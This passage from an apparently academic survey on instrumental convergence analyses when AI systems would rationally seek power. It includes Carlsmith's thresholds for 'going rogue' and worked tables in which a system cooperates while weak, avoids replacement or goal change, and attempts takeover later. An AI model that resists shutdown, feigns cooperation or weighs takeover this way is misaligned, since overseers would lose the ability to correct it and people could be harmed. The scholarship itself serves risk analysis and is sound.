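Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in this position can always get its favorite outcome, so no other situation could have higher expected utility for it. Absolute power therefore ranks at least as high as any alternative regardless of the agent's goals, although many other pairs of situations cannot be ranked without knowing those goals.

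Some agents would still gain nothing from absolute power. For example, the inspector who dislikes only the market can already make sure of a use she likes by removing its ticket. Absolute power is guaranteed to be strictly better for every agent with preferences only when the alternative doesn't let the agent completely rule out even one outcome.

Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney points out that small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive as absolute power. If the resident could give any use a probability of 98 percent and leave 1 percent for each of the others, someone who likes only one use would have an expected utility of 0.98, compared with 0.6 as the promoter. The inspector who dislikes only the market would drop from 1 to 0.99.

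Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Most of them will be tempted to seek it unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal. This agrees with Bostrom's greater confidence about singletons. Whether an agent is tempted depends on both the power within its reach and the life it could have without that power.

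In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive powerful AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that assuming more about the environment can strengthen arguments from instrumental convergence. If people constantly destroyed AI systems and replaced them with better ones, took the products of their labor and frustrated most of their goals, they argue, a desire for power or self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In Tarsney's framework, systems treated this way would have poor prospects if they did not seek power, so they would have more to gain from seeking it.

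The thesis may predict much less if AI systems operate among many rivals, as people do. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for near-absolute power. Tarsney notes that pursuing power in such a world usually carries great risks and closes off some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. To predict whether an agent would seek power, an observer would then need to know how much the agent valued those options.

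How much power an agent has also depends on how others will respond to it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having to take it from the others. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else could prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when agents that seek power will also have reason to disempower others.

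A world of rivals isn't necessarily safer, even if the thesis predicts less about it. Cappelen and colleagues compare a future with one superintelligent AI to a future with many. In their simplest model, humanity survives the first only if that AI is aligned with human values. In the second, some of the AIs are aligned, and if all the AIs bargain peacefully, the aligned ones secure a share of the world's resources and humanity survives. But the AIs might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or the aligned ones might be less capable and so have less bargaining power. Cappelen and colleagues find it difficult to say which future would be better for humanity.

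## The view that dependence on the situation weakens the thesis

Skeptics agree with Turner and Tarsney that convergence depends on an agent's situation, but they see this as a more serious problem for the thesis. They argue that if an observer has to describe a system's options, their drawbacks and the system's probable goals before predicting whether it will seek power, then the prediction rests mostly on that description, and general reasoning about intelligent agents adds little.

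Gallow gives the most detailed version of this argument, in response to Bostrom's claim that an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow asks how much of that claim an observer could establish by knowing only that the machine is rational, and not what it wants.

### Why valuable things may not be worth pursuing

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that pursuing it would be rational, and only the second predicts behavior.

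The claim about value is easy to establish with a convenient definition of power. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, more power is always worth having. But so are birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena, if getting them requires no sacrifice, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will seek those. If power means having more options, the claim may be false, because more options take longer to consider and may make neighbors with fewer options resentful. Turner's theorems don't account for the time spent considering options, because his agents find the best policy without any effort.

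Gallow also objects to the common argument that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources and will therefore probably try to gain them. The phrase could mean that the resources would help the system if it had them, or that trying to get them would be rational. People tend to defend the claim in the first sense and then draw conclusions from it in the second.

Some people have told Gallow that gaining power would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that the distinction would hardly matter. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply if the agent might mind the act itself, as a machine devoted to calculating π might mind every second away from its calculations. It is less convincing when the only drawback is the time or energy used.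 A more capable agent can often do the same job with less of both, which reduces the drawback for agents with a wide range of goals.

Even a very capable agent may have no use for the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or develop new technology would delay the delivery. But the example depends on the store being nearby. If the nearest milk were on another continent, the same goal would give the agent a reason to get an airplane.

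### An agent with random desires

Gallow calls his imaginary superintelligent agent Sia. Her desires assign a number to each "world", which is a complete way that things might turn out. The observer knows nothing about these numbers and treats them as random draws that meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value for her.
- A value above that average is as likely as one equally far below it.
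- Her value for one world gives no information about her value for any other.

In Gallow's sense, an act is convergent if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* available acts. This is a very low standard. If she has ten available acts, one she has an 11 percent chance of choosing is convergent.

Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so he proves what he can about all decisions and then looks at particular ones. He mostly considers what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which the description of each world includes what Sia did, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He thinks this is the right way to model real agents, which may care about how they get their results.

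For any act in a grand world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make that act the best one. Gallow points out that this is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what agents will probably do. But Gallow's Proposition 3 is about probabilities, and it states that if Sia has a one-off choice, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one.

This is because every set of desires that favors act A over act B has a counterpart that favors B over A by the same margin. The counterpart comes from reflecting every value around the average, so that a world 5 points above average becomes one 5 points below. Both sets of desires are equally likely, so neither act has an advantage.

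### Leaving less to chance

With three or more acts, one can be the most likely to be the best even though it has an even chance of beating each of the others separately. Suppose Sia has to choose among three doors. Two each lead to a known room, and the third leads to one of four other rooms at random. Her values for the six rooms are independent draws from the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

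The third door's expected utility is the average of four draws, so it varies only half as much as the value of a single room. Because it is rarely very high, the third door is best for only about 28 percent of possible desires, compared with 36 percent for each of the other doors.

If the third door led to a huge number of rooms, its value would almost exactly equal the average. It would be best only when both known rooms were worse than average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that in a grand world decision with *n* acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being the best, which is a quarter when there are three acts.

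This bias can be large. If Sia has 11 acts to choose from, one that spreads its chances over a huge number of outcomes might be best in only about one in 1,024 cases, compared with one in 11 if all the acts were equally likely to be best. But the reduction is spread across the other ten acts, so each one's chance of being best rises only from 9.1 to about 10 percent. The bias is therefore much more useful for predicting which act Sia will avoid than which she will choose.

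Gallow sees no reason to think that acts which leave less to chance are generally the ones on Bostrom's list. Sia may not know what she will choose after improving her mind, so cognitive enhancement could make her future less predictable. If she is very disruptive, her survival could leave more to chance than her death. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to eliminate them could depend heavily on how they responded.

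### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow does find support for one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. Suppose Sia will end up with either *a* or *b*. She can choose whichever she prefers if she keeps her desires, but if she changes them, her new desires will make her choose *a*.

If she cares only about *a* and *b*, she can't lose by keeping her desires, and she gains if she prefers *b*. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she will probably keep them, because keeping them lets her choose between two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. Having more options after the change wouldn't help her, because she would choose among them according to her new desires.

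Decisions where this bias disappears are easy to describe. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. Over ten turns, she can press the left button five times if she lets her desires change back and forth, but she can't press it at all if she insists on keeping her present desires.

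*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges goal preservation more directly. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Gallow's result can still hold if rationality requires Sia to judge the whole future by the desires she has when she decides. She still has her old desires at that point, and judged by them, changing them may be a mistake.

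The same mechanism gives Sia a bias towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose a game offers her a different prize on each of five days and ends as soon as she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, she should wait on the first day in four cases out of five. Gallow finds the same bias whether Sia commits to a complete plan at the start or decides at each stage by predicting what she will do later. This agrees with Turner's results about keeping options open.

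However, an option that leaves more choices open can be less safe. Gallow imagines that Sia can either end the game and stay alive for certain, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most two rounds, and the values she assigns to its five possible endings are independent and normally distributed, she plays at least one round for about 64 percent of possible desires, because two of her three plans involve playing.

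That result assumes that how much Sia values living without having played is unrelated to how much she values living after one round. A commenter on Gallow's 2023 forum draft of the paper objected that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. If Sia cares only about whether she ends up alive, and is equally likely to prefer life or death, she plays only half the time. Extra kinds of death caused a similar problem for Turner's theorems, where the result also depended on counting near-duplicates as separate outcomes.

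Gallow's results therefore differ in how much an observer has to know about the decision:

| Result for random desires | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| Any two acts are equally likely to be the better one | Every one-off decision |
| Each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being best | Every one-off grand world decision |
| Acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best | Every one-off grand world decision with three or more acts, if desires are normally distributed |
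| Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them | Many decisions, depending on what the change would do |
| Sia is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later | Decisions with several stages, if other things are equal |

### When the biases conflict

Another commenter on the draft objected that Gallow's models don't include anything like improving technology or gaining resources, so they can't show that Sia wouldn't do these things. The commenter proposed an environment that lasts a million steps and whose state is a list of 1,000 numbers. Sia can make small changes to the numbers, or first spend time on technology that lets her make larger ones. The commenter expected that, for most randomly drawn goals, Sia would improve her technology early and use it later.

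Gallow replied that two biases would have opposite effects. If improving technology gives Sia more choices, more of her possible plans begin with improving it, which makes her more likely to do so. But those plans may also be less predictable, which makes her less likely to choose them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The commenter then changed the example so that neither bias applied. Nothing in it was random, and Sia had the same number of available actions with or without the new technology. The commenter also argued that Proposition 3 makes the wrong comparison. It compares one complete plan with another, such as a million small changes with one improvement followed by 999,999 larger changes. The two plans may well be equally likely to be better, but nearly all of the best plans for different goals might still begin with the improvement, which is what people usually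 mean by instrumental convergence.

A small example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose that at each step Sia can turn a dial one notch in either direction, leave it alone, or fit a bigger handle that makes each later turn move the dial ten notches. She wants the dial to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be at any position within a certain distance of where the dial starts.

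| Steps left | Farthest possible target | Share of targets for which Sia should fit the handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 notches | None |
| 2 | 100 notches | 94% |
| 2 | 5 notches | None |

When Sia has two steps left and a distant target, fitting the handle is a strongly convergent choice, which supports the commenter. But the share falls from 94 percent to zero if she has one fewer step, or if she starts close to every target she might have. An observer who knows these conditions can predict her choice very well, but her intelligence alone gives no basis for a prediction.

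The form of Sia's desires matters too. Suppose she assigns an independent random value to every final position, so that whether she likes position 10 is no guide to whether she likes position 9. With two steps, she can reach five positions without the handle and three with it, with one position in both groups. Fitting the handle is then strictly better for only two-sevenths of possible desires. Gallow's independence assumption would therefore hide the convergence in the second row. Real agents often care about being near a target, so the assumption probably makes this kind of convergence look rarer than it is.

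### What Tarsney's results can answer

Tarsney's results fill part of the gap the commenter complained about. Gallow's Proposition 3 compares individual plans, while Tarsney compares everything an agent could do from one situation with everything it could do from another. The inspector and the promoter from the town planning example show the difference. Removing the park ticket and adding two school tickets are each better for half of Gallow's random desires. But with independent and uniform values, being the inspector is better for two-thirds of residents, because they can wait to see which ticket they most want to remove.

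Tarsney's argument also doesn't require desires to be independent or symmetric around an average. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, every agent that maximizes expected utility can do at least as well in the first. In a similar example from Gallow, Sia can bring about any world for certain, or take an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. Unless she likes all the worlds equally, one of the certain acts is better than the uncertain one.

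Gallow replies that this works only if the worlds leave out what Sia did. In a grand world decision, she might enjoy not knowing what will happen, which could make the gamble best. Two different acts never lead to the same world in such a decision, so neither can lead to every world that the other can. Tarsney can still compare them by relabeling their outcomes, but in general this shows only that an agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the one with less.

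His results don't support self-preservation in the roulette example either. The safe option guarantees one outcome, while every plan that involves playing is a gamble, so neither ranks above the other under any of his four definitions.

### Small biases and high stakes

Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is still very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination might still be very unlikely.

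However, a prediction about a class of acts can be reliable even if each act in the class is unlikely. If nine of Sia's ten options are different ways of taking resources from people, and each option has a 10 percent chance, the chance that she takes resources is 90 percent. This reply depends on a defensible way to count acts, since splitting one act into many could produce almost any result.

A small increase in probability may also matter if the harm is large enough. With about 8 billion people alive, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Gallow's argument against calling catastrophe the default outcome is compatible with this concern, and he says the "grains of truth" in the thesis may give people reason to worry.

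But high stakes don't show whether a bias raises or lowers the risk of extinction. Gallow argues that eliminating people could leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents tend to create new decisions for her. It could also be riskier than leaving them alone, and people might be useful for whatever she wants. If nobody can tell which effect the biases have, that is a bigger problem than their small size. The stakes would still be a good reason to learn more about the goals and options that real systems will have.

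### From seeking some power to causing a catastrophe

Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as well as Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that things like power would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

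Most people's behavior is evidence for the first two claims and against the third. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. He thinks people don't try partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find ruling the world unappealing.

A defender can reply that AI systems might not share that distaste. Thorstad agrees that their goals may be somewhat misaligned, meaning undesirable from a human point of view, but he thinks the argument needs much more than that. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. To support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that feasible gains would outweigh the harm. The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares describes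 the second kind of agent, which takes resources from a region it cares about because it gains more elsewhere, but it does not address how often training will produce such agents.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce misaligned AI systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more medical trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also discusses a simpler system that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, and he argues that a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make that mistake.

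GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by a badly worded request. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do over a long task, with tools and a chance to gain something by ignoring people's wishes. An agent can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad's examples still make it harder to assume that a superintelligence would follow its instructions as literally as Russell's machine does.

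### Thorstad's objections to the 2021 theorems

Thorstad first objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support a different premise from the one in dispute. If an AI system already wanted to disempower people, its reasons to avoid shutdown would help explain why they couldn't simply switch it off. But a system can have reasons to avoid shutdown without having any reason to disempower people.

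Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will also tend to gather resources at others' expense, and Thorstad considers two ways to support this from their theorems. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open, but its preference for more options could be too weak to justify a catastrophe. The second is that agents seek power in Turner's sense, meaning a better position from which to achieve their goals, but an agent that wants to save whales or benefit humanity would also seek power in this sense.

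This is a serious gap in the argument, but details of the situation could close it. If an agent can avoid shutdown only by taking control away from its operators, then a strong enough reason to stay on is also a reason to take control. If it can finish its task before anyone switches it off, it has no such reason. The theorems don't determine which of these situations a real system will be in.

Thorstad uses his Dreamland case to raise a separate problem, which he calls "threat durability". He argues that a danger isn't lasting if designers can remove it by adding sheep-counting states.

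Thorstad's last objection is that the rearranged reward functions Turner and colleagues count matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2, so it wants to shut down. Many rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its actual values.

He compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Someone could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and might value these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. If the four numbers were assigned to the options at random, a crime would have the highest value in three-quarters of the arrangements. Nobody thinks a decent person was lucky not to become a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Adding more possible crimes wouldn't make the person more dangerous either.

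Turner and colleagues can answer that their count represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals. But observers usually know something about how developers trained a real AI system. A commenter on Gallow's draft went further and said that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one the actual training process produces. On that view, "most goals" has no useful meaning until someone specifies the training process.

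The comparison with a decent person assumes that the upbringing worked. Developers are trying to find out whether training reliably gives AI systems good values, so they can't assume that it does. Thorstad acknowledges that the training would be imperfect, but he expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality that it would rather shut itself down than disempower humanity. That expectation is also a claim about training, and the failure of a counting argument doesn't establish it.

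Thorstad sees his objections as an extension of Gallow's work. Many writers hoped to derive power-seeking from very few assumptions about AI systems, but both philosophers think the argument needs much more information. For Thorstad, this includes how a system is built, what it can learn and where its developers train it. An argument that supplies this information could still succeed, but its conclusion would apply only to systems that fit the description.

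### Whether the thesis is coherent

Arepo (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 October 2026. He argues that the concept has always had a murky definition, perhaps too murky to have yielded any meaningful predictions, and suspects that nobody can fix it. He says he is not an expert in the field and describes the post as a work in progress.

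Arepo counts instrumental convergence among the sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, and he thinks such predictions have rarely come true. On his best reading of what the thesis predicted, it does much worse than a good general model of AI behavior should. He believes it still strongly influences forecasts of an AI takeover, including through recent discussion of an attack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that these forecasts may misdirect charitable work, or even cause harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

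The charge of vagueness is fair for many informal uses of the term, such as Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of situations". It is harder to argue that the definition can't be made precise, because Turner's optimality probability, Tarsney's three grades of convergence and Gallow's 1/*n* test are all precise enough to support proofs. However, these definitions can give different answers about the same choice. If Sia has ten options and chooses one of them 11 percent of the time, that option is convergent by Gallow's test, even though a forecaster who predicted it would be wrong 89 percent of the time.

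A poor record for armchair predictions is a good reason to start with low confidence in this one, but it doesn't show whether a more specific version is true. Arepo wants to replace the thesis with a framework better supported by evidence. The dial example suggests that such a framework could keep some of the thesis's reasoning. Someone who had watched agents use the dial and knew how many steps they had left could predict when they would fit the bigger handle, then watch to see whether the prediction was right.

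## How capability level changes what is worth pursuing

We can predict when agents will fit the bigger handle to the dial only if the agents know the handle exists. An agent that hadn't noticed it would turn the dial one notch at a time, even with a distant target and plenty of steps left. Another agent with the same goal and starting state could fit the handle immediately. Defenders of the fixed-drive view expect such differences to fade as agents become more capable, with the strongest agents seeking power most reliably.

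### How knowledge can reverse the direction of power-seeking

POWER measures what a perfect agent could achieve from a state, which may be far more than a real agent could. In Appendix C of their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which the reader picks a winning lottery ticket. But it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win.

Their example has five final states, two on the left and three on the right. In every state where the agent has a choice, it has 10^(10^10) possible actions (1 followed by ten billion zeros). At the start, half of these actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to the other. On the right, exactly one action leads to each of two hidden final states, and all the rest lead to the third, ordinary one.

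An agent that knows nothing about this map and tries random actions in a simulator will soon learn to reach the three ordinary states, but it has practically no chance of finding the two hidden ones. Finding them is like guessing a long password, where one string opens the account and nearly every other produces the same error message.

Turner and colleagues adapt POWER to such agents by using the best policy the agent knows for each reward function, instead of the best policy there is. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the values are:

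| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER after going left | POWER after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach the three ordinary states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five states | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The partly informed agent has more POWER on the left, where it can choose between two outcomes, than on the right, where it can find only one. The fully informed agent has more POWER on the right. An agent that had found only one of the hidden states would have a POWER of 2/3 on either side, so the right side offers more POWER only after the second discovery.

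The agents' choices change in the same way. The partly informed agent goes left for two-thirds of reward functions, while the fully informed agent goes right for three-fifths. Someone who had watched only partly informed agents might conclude that agents in this world tend to go left, and would then wrongly predict that more capable agents do too. A complete claim of convergence therefore has to specify both the starting state and what the agent can find.

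The example also shows when learning is worthwhile. At the start, learning about the hidden states would change the partly informed agent's destination for two-fifths of reward functions and raise its POWER from 3/4 to 5/6. If the agent has already gone right, the same knowledge raises its POWER from 1/2 to 3/4. If it has gone left, it gains nothing from the knowledge however long its future is, even though Omohundro expected self-improvement to benefit agents with long futures.

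### Caring about the future and being able to see it

Turner distinguished between caring little about later rewards, which the discount rate measures, and being unable to plan more than a few steps ahead. The student choosing between trade school and college illustrates the difference.

Suppose some students know what kind of choice each school offers, but can't see far enough ahead to tell which careers lie behind it. They know that trade school leads to one career next year or two others a year later, and that college leads to two careers next year. To them, any of the three careers is equally likely to be the one that trade school offers directly. The share of reward functions for which they should go to trade school first depends on how patient they are:

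| Student | Knows which careers each school leads to | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (γ = 0.9) | 33% | 64% |
| Impatient (γ = 0.5) | 33% | None |

Students who can see the careers can go straight to the right school however patient they are, but patience makes a large difference to those who can't. At γ = 0.9, a student with a limited view should choose trade school if their second-favorite career is worth less than 80 percent of their favorite. Trade school guarantees that they can reach the favorite eventually, while college might rule it out. For an impatient student, the possible delay outweighs that guarantee.

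The patient students' case supports Turner's remark, in the comments on his 2019 post, that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent with this second limitation. If these students could see one year further, two-thirds of those who should now choose trade school would have reason to switch to college, and a third of the others would have reason to switch to trade school. The share choosing trade school would fall from 64 to 33 percent, so better foresight would make these students seek power less often.

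Kosoy suggested that gaining power is safer than heading directly for a goal when an agent's map might be wrong. How much this matters depends on how likely an error is. At γ = 0.9, trade school was the better choice for 37 percent of reward functions when there was a 5 percent chance that college would close both its programs, 73 percent when the chance was 20 percent, and 93 percent when it was 50 percent.

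Better forecasting weakens this reason to seek power. If students could find out before choosing whether the college programs would close, all of them would choose trade school when the programs were going to close, which happens one time in five. A third would choose trade school when the programs were going to stay open. Overall, 47 percent would choose trade school, compared with 73 percent of students who have to guess.

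However, this reason applies only to agents that know their maps may be wrong. A student who is mistakenly certain that the programs will stay open should be no more likely to choose trade school than before. Less capable agents may therefore seek more power than more capable ones if they recognize their limits, but not if they are overconfident.

### Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue

Nobody tries to stop a student from going to trade school. An AI system that tries to take power from people might fail and lose what it already has, so it also has to consider its chances. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, analyzes this choice in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He uses "going rogue" for seeking power in problematic ways that the system's developers did not intend, and lists three sets of prerequisites for doing so rationally:

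- **Agency.** The system makes plans, its plans drive its behavior, and it follows them through. It also considers plans that involve going rogue.
- **Motivation.** The system cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, and cares about them far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith's earlier version of the framework calls these goal-content prerequisites.
- **Incentives.** The system prefers its best plan for going rogue to its best alternative, given everything it cares about.

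Capability affects which options a system considers. A system that never thinks of a profitable theft won't attempt it, just as the partly informed agent in Appendix C never reaches the hidden states. Capability also affects how far ahead a system must care about outcomes before gaining resources is worthwhile. In Carlsmith's example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task could use more computing power, but might not have time to break into other machines to get it. A system that could hack faster would have time to do so before the same deadline.

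Carlsmith thinks companies will probably build systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, because useful assistants and employees have to make plans and produce results. He is less sure about the incentives, even for superintelligent systems. He also says he left instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work, including his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Even if a system has some incentive to seek power, other considerations may outweigh it.

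### How likely success has to be

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the earlier version, Carlsmith assumes that a system weighs its options roughly by expected value and has a fairly accurate idea of its chances. His framework then implies a simple threshold. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to gain power succeeds. Let *S* and *F* be the values the system assigns to success and failure, and let *D* be the value of its default, meaning its best alternative to making the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile if

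*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *D*

As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

*p* > (*D* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, the required chance of success equals the value of the default. Raising the default from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the required chance from 50 to 90 percent.

Carlsmith illustrates his framework with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to move abroad and live under a false identity. With some illustrative values, her threshold depends on her situation as follows:

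| Employee's situation | Default | Failure | Success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a tolerable job | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Loves her job | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Has a tolerable job but would hate living abroad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Has a tolerable job but faces a long prison sentence if caught | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 75% |
| Has a tolerable job and little to lose if caught | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 17% |
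| Is about to lose her job | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

Her 50% chance of success is high enough only in the last two rows. If she also objects to lying and stealing, success is worth less to her, and failure may be too, since she might have to lie and steal before getting caught.

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue it, and the threshold helps measure the gap between them. Getting away with $10 million would be useful to the employee in every row, because success is always worth more than her default, but whether she should try depends on her chances.

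Thorstad notes that people also use instrumental convergence to argue that alignment is difficult, because useful goals for which power would not be valuable are hard to find. The threshold suggests that developers may not always need such goals. A system that would benefit from power can still have good reason not to seek it if its default is good enough and its chance of success is low enough. This protection may disappear if the system becomes more capable.

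### When gaining power is easy

Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt would be highly likely to succeed, and "non-easy" if success is less certain but still a realistic possibility. A system for which power-seeking is easy can practically ignore what would happen if it failed. Seeking power is worthwhile for such a system if it prefers success even slightly to what it would get by default.

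In an example of Bostrom's, an AI system whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to make extra sure that it has succeeded. Suppose the system is already 99.9 percent sure that the paperclip exists. A successful takeover would make it certain, but a failed one would lead people to destroy the paperclip. The takeover is then worth attempting only if it is more than 99.9 percent likely to succeed. Carlsmith similarly says that even a 1 percent chance of losing the paperclip would make the plan less appealing. But if a failed takeover would leave the paperclip alone, any chance of success would be enough.

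A very capable system may also have many ways to gain power. This is different from having one method that is almost certain to work, although Carlsmith expects the two to go together. A high chance of success makes the risk of failure matter less, while having many methods makes it easier to avoid acts the system dislikes. If a system strongly objects to lying and its only route to power requires it, even certain success may be worth less to it than not seeking power. With many routes, it may find one that involves nothing it counts as a lie. Carlsmith thinks developers could still block most routes if they could reliably give systems a range of aversions, including one to taking over at all.

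The quality of what the system would gain matters too. Carlsmith compares a peaceful kingdom that someone could have for nothing with one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. A more capable conqueror might be able to take the kingdom intact, which would raise the value of success as well as its probability.

The classic argument for AI takeover usually assumes a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system would have reason to take over even if it only slightly preferred power to its default outcome. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be in this position if AI capabilities rose very quickly. He doesn't consider it obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already be helping people with security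 and oversight, and rival developers would have powerful systems of their own.

### What weaker systems have reason to do

The default matters more to a system that is less sure of success. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggested that an AI system could try to win the right to own its labor, then sell its services and legally buy an enormous number of paperclips. War would be expensive and risky, especially since other AI systems might fight back. The commenter argued that even if a takeover became easier, it might still not be worthwhile, because its advantage over compromise might also shrink.

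Greater capability can raise the threshold for attempting a takeover as well as the chance of success, because it can make a system's default more valuable. Suppose a system's chance of a successful takeover rises from 30 to 60 percent, but it also becomes so useful that the value of its default rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Attempting a takeover isn't worthwhile before or after the improvement. It would be worthwhile at a 95 percent chance of success, unless the value of the default had also risen to 0.95.

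Another commenter was much more pessimistic and expected such systems to value peaceful alternatives at close to zero, because the systems' values would hardly overlap with ours. If the peaceful alternative is worth 0.05, a 6 percent chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. The two commenters disagree mostly about what people could offer AI systems that those systems would want, and knowing how capable the systems are doesn't settle that question.

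A weak system may also have the option of waiting. Suppose an attempt now has a 30 percent chance of success, but the system expects this to rise to 80 percent if it keeps improving. The default is worth 0.5, and success and failure are worth 1 and 0. The developers might replace the system or change its goals before it improves, which it would also value at 0. Its options then have these expected values:

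| Chance of surviving unchanged | Attempt now | Cooperate permanently | Cooperate now and attempt later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the system should cooperate for now and make its attempt later. In the second, it should act immediately, even though it will probably fail. Waiting is better than acting now if the chance of surviving unchanged is above 37.5 percent.

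A system that is waiting may behave exactly like one that will always cooperate, so a weak system's good behavior is limited evidence of what it will do when it is stronger. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that cooperates with people only while this helps it calculate digits of pi. The table also shows that a desperate system may rationally make an attempt with poor odds. Its developers could discourage this by making the default more attractive or the attempt less likely to succeed.

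Self-improvement has uneven benefits below the threshold. If the default is worth 0.5 and the system doesn't expect further improvement, raising its chance of a successful takeover from 30 to 45 percent is worth nothing, because the system still shouldn't attempt one. Raising the chance to 60 percent is worth 0.1. But skills that also help with its ordinary work may be valuable immediately, so a weak system could have good reason to improve itself long before it has any reason to seek power over people.

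Weak systems might also join forces, but Carlsmith points out that allies with different goals have to share what they gain. Suppose four systems have an 80 percent chance of success together, and each values its quarter of the power at 0.25. Joining is then worth 0.2 to each system, so none should join if its default is worth 0.5. Even if its default is worth only 0.1, a system with a 30 percent chance of succeeding alone should act alone, because that is worth 0.3. Systems that want the same outcome don't need to divide the gains. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to share goals more often than different models do, but he notes that each copy might want power only for itself. He also thinks that anyone predicting an alliance of AI systems has to explain why they would prefer it to continued cooperation with people.

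### Whether capability comes before the goal

These calculations all assume a system that can already compare plans. The critic who told Turner that studying optimal policies was misguided also questioned how training would produce such a system. The critic agreed that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop strong convergent instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But a randomly initialized neural network trained on the same function would probably settle into mediocre behavior early on and never develop anything like a goal.

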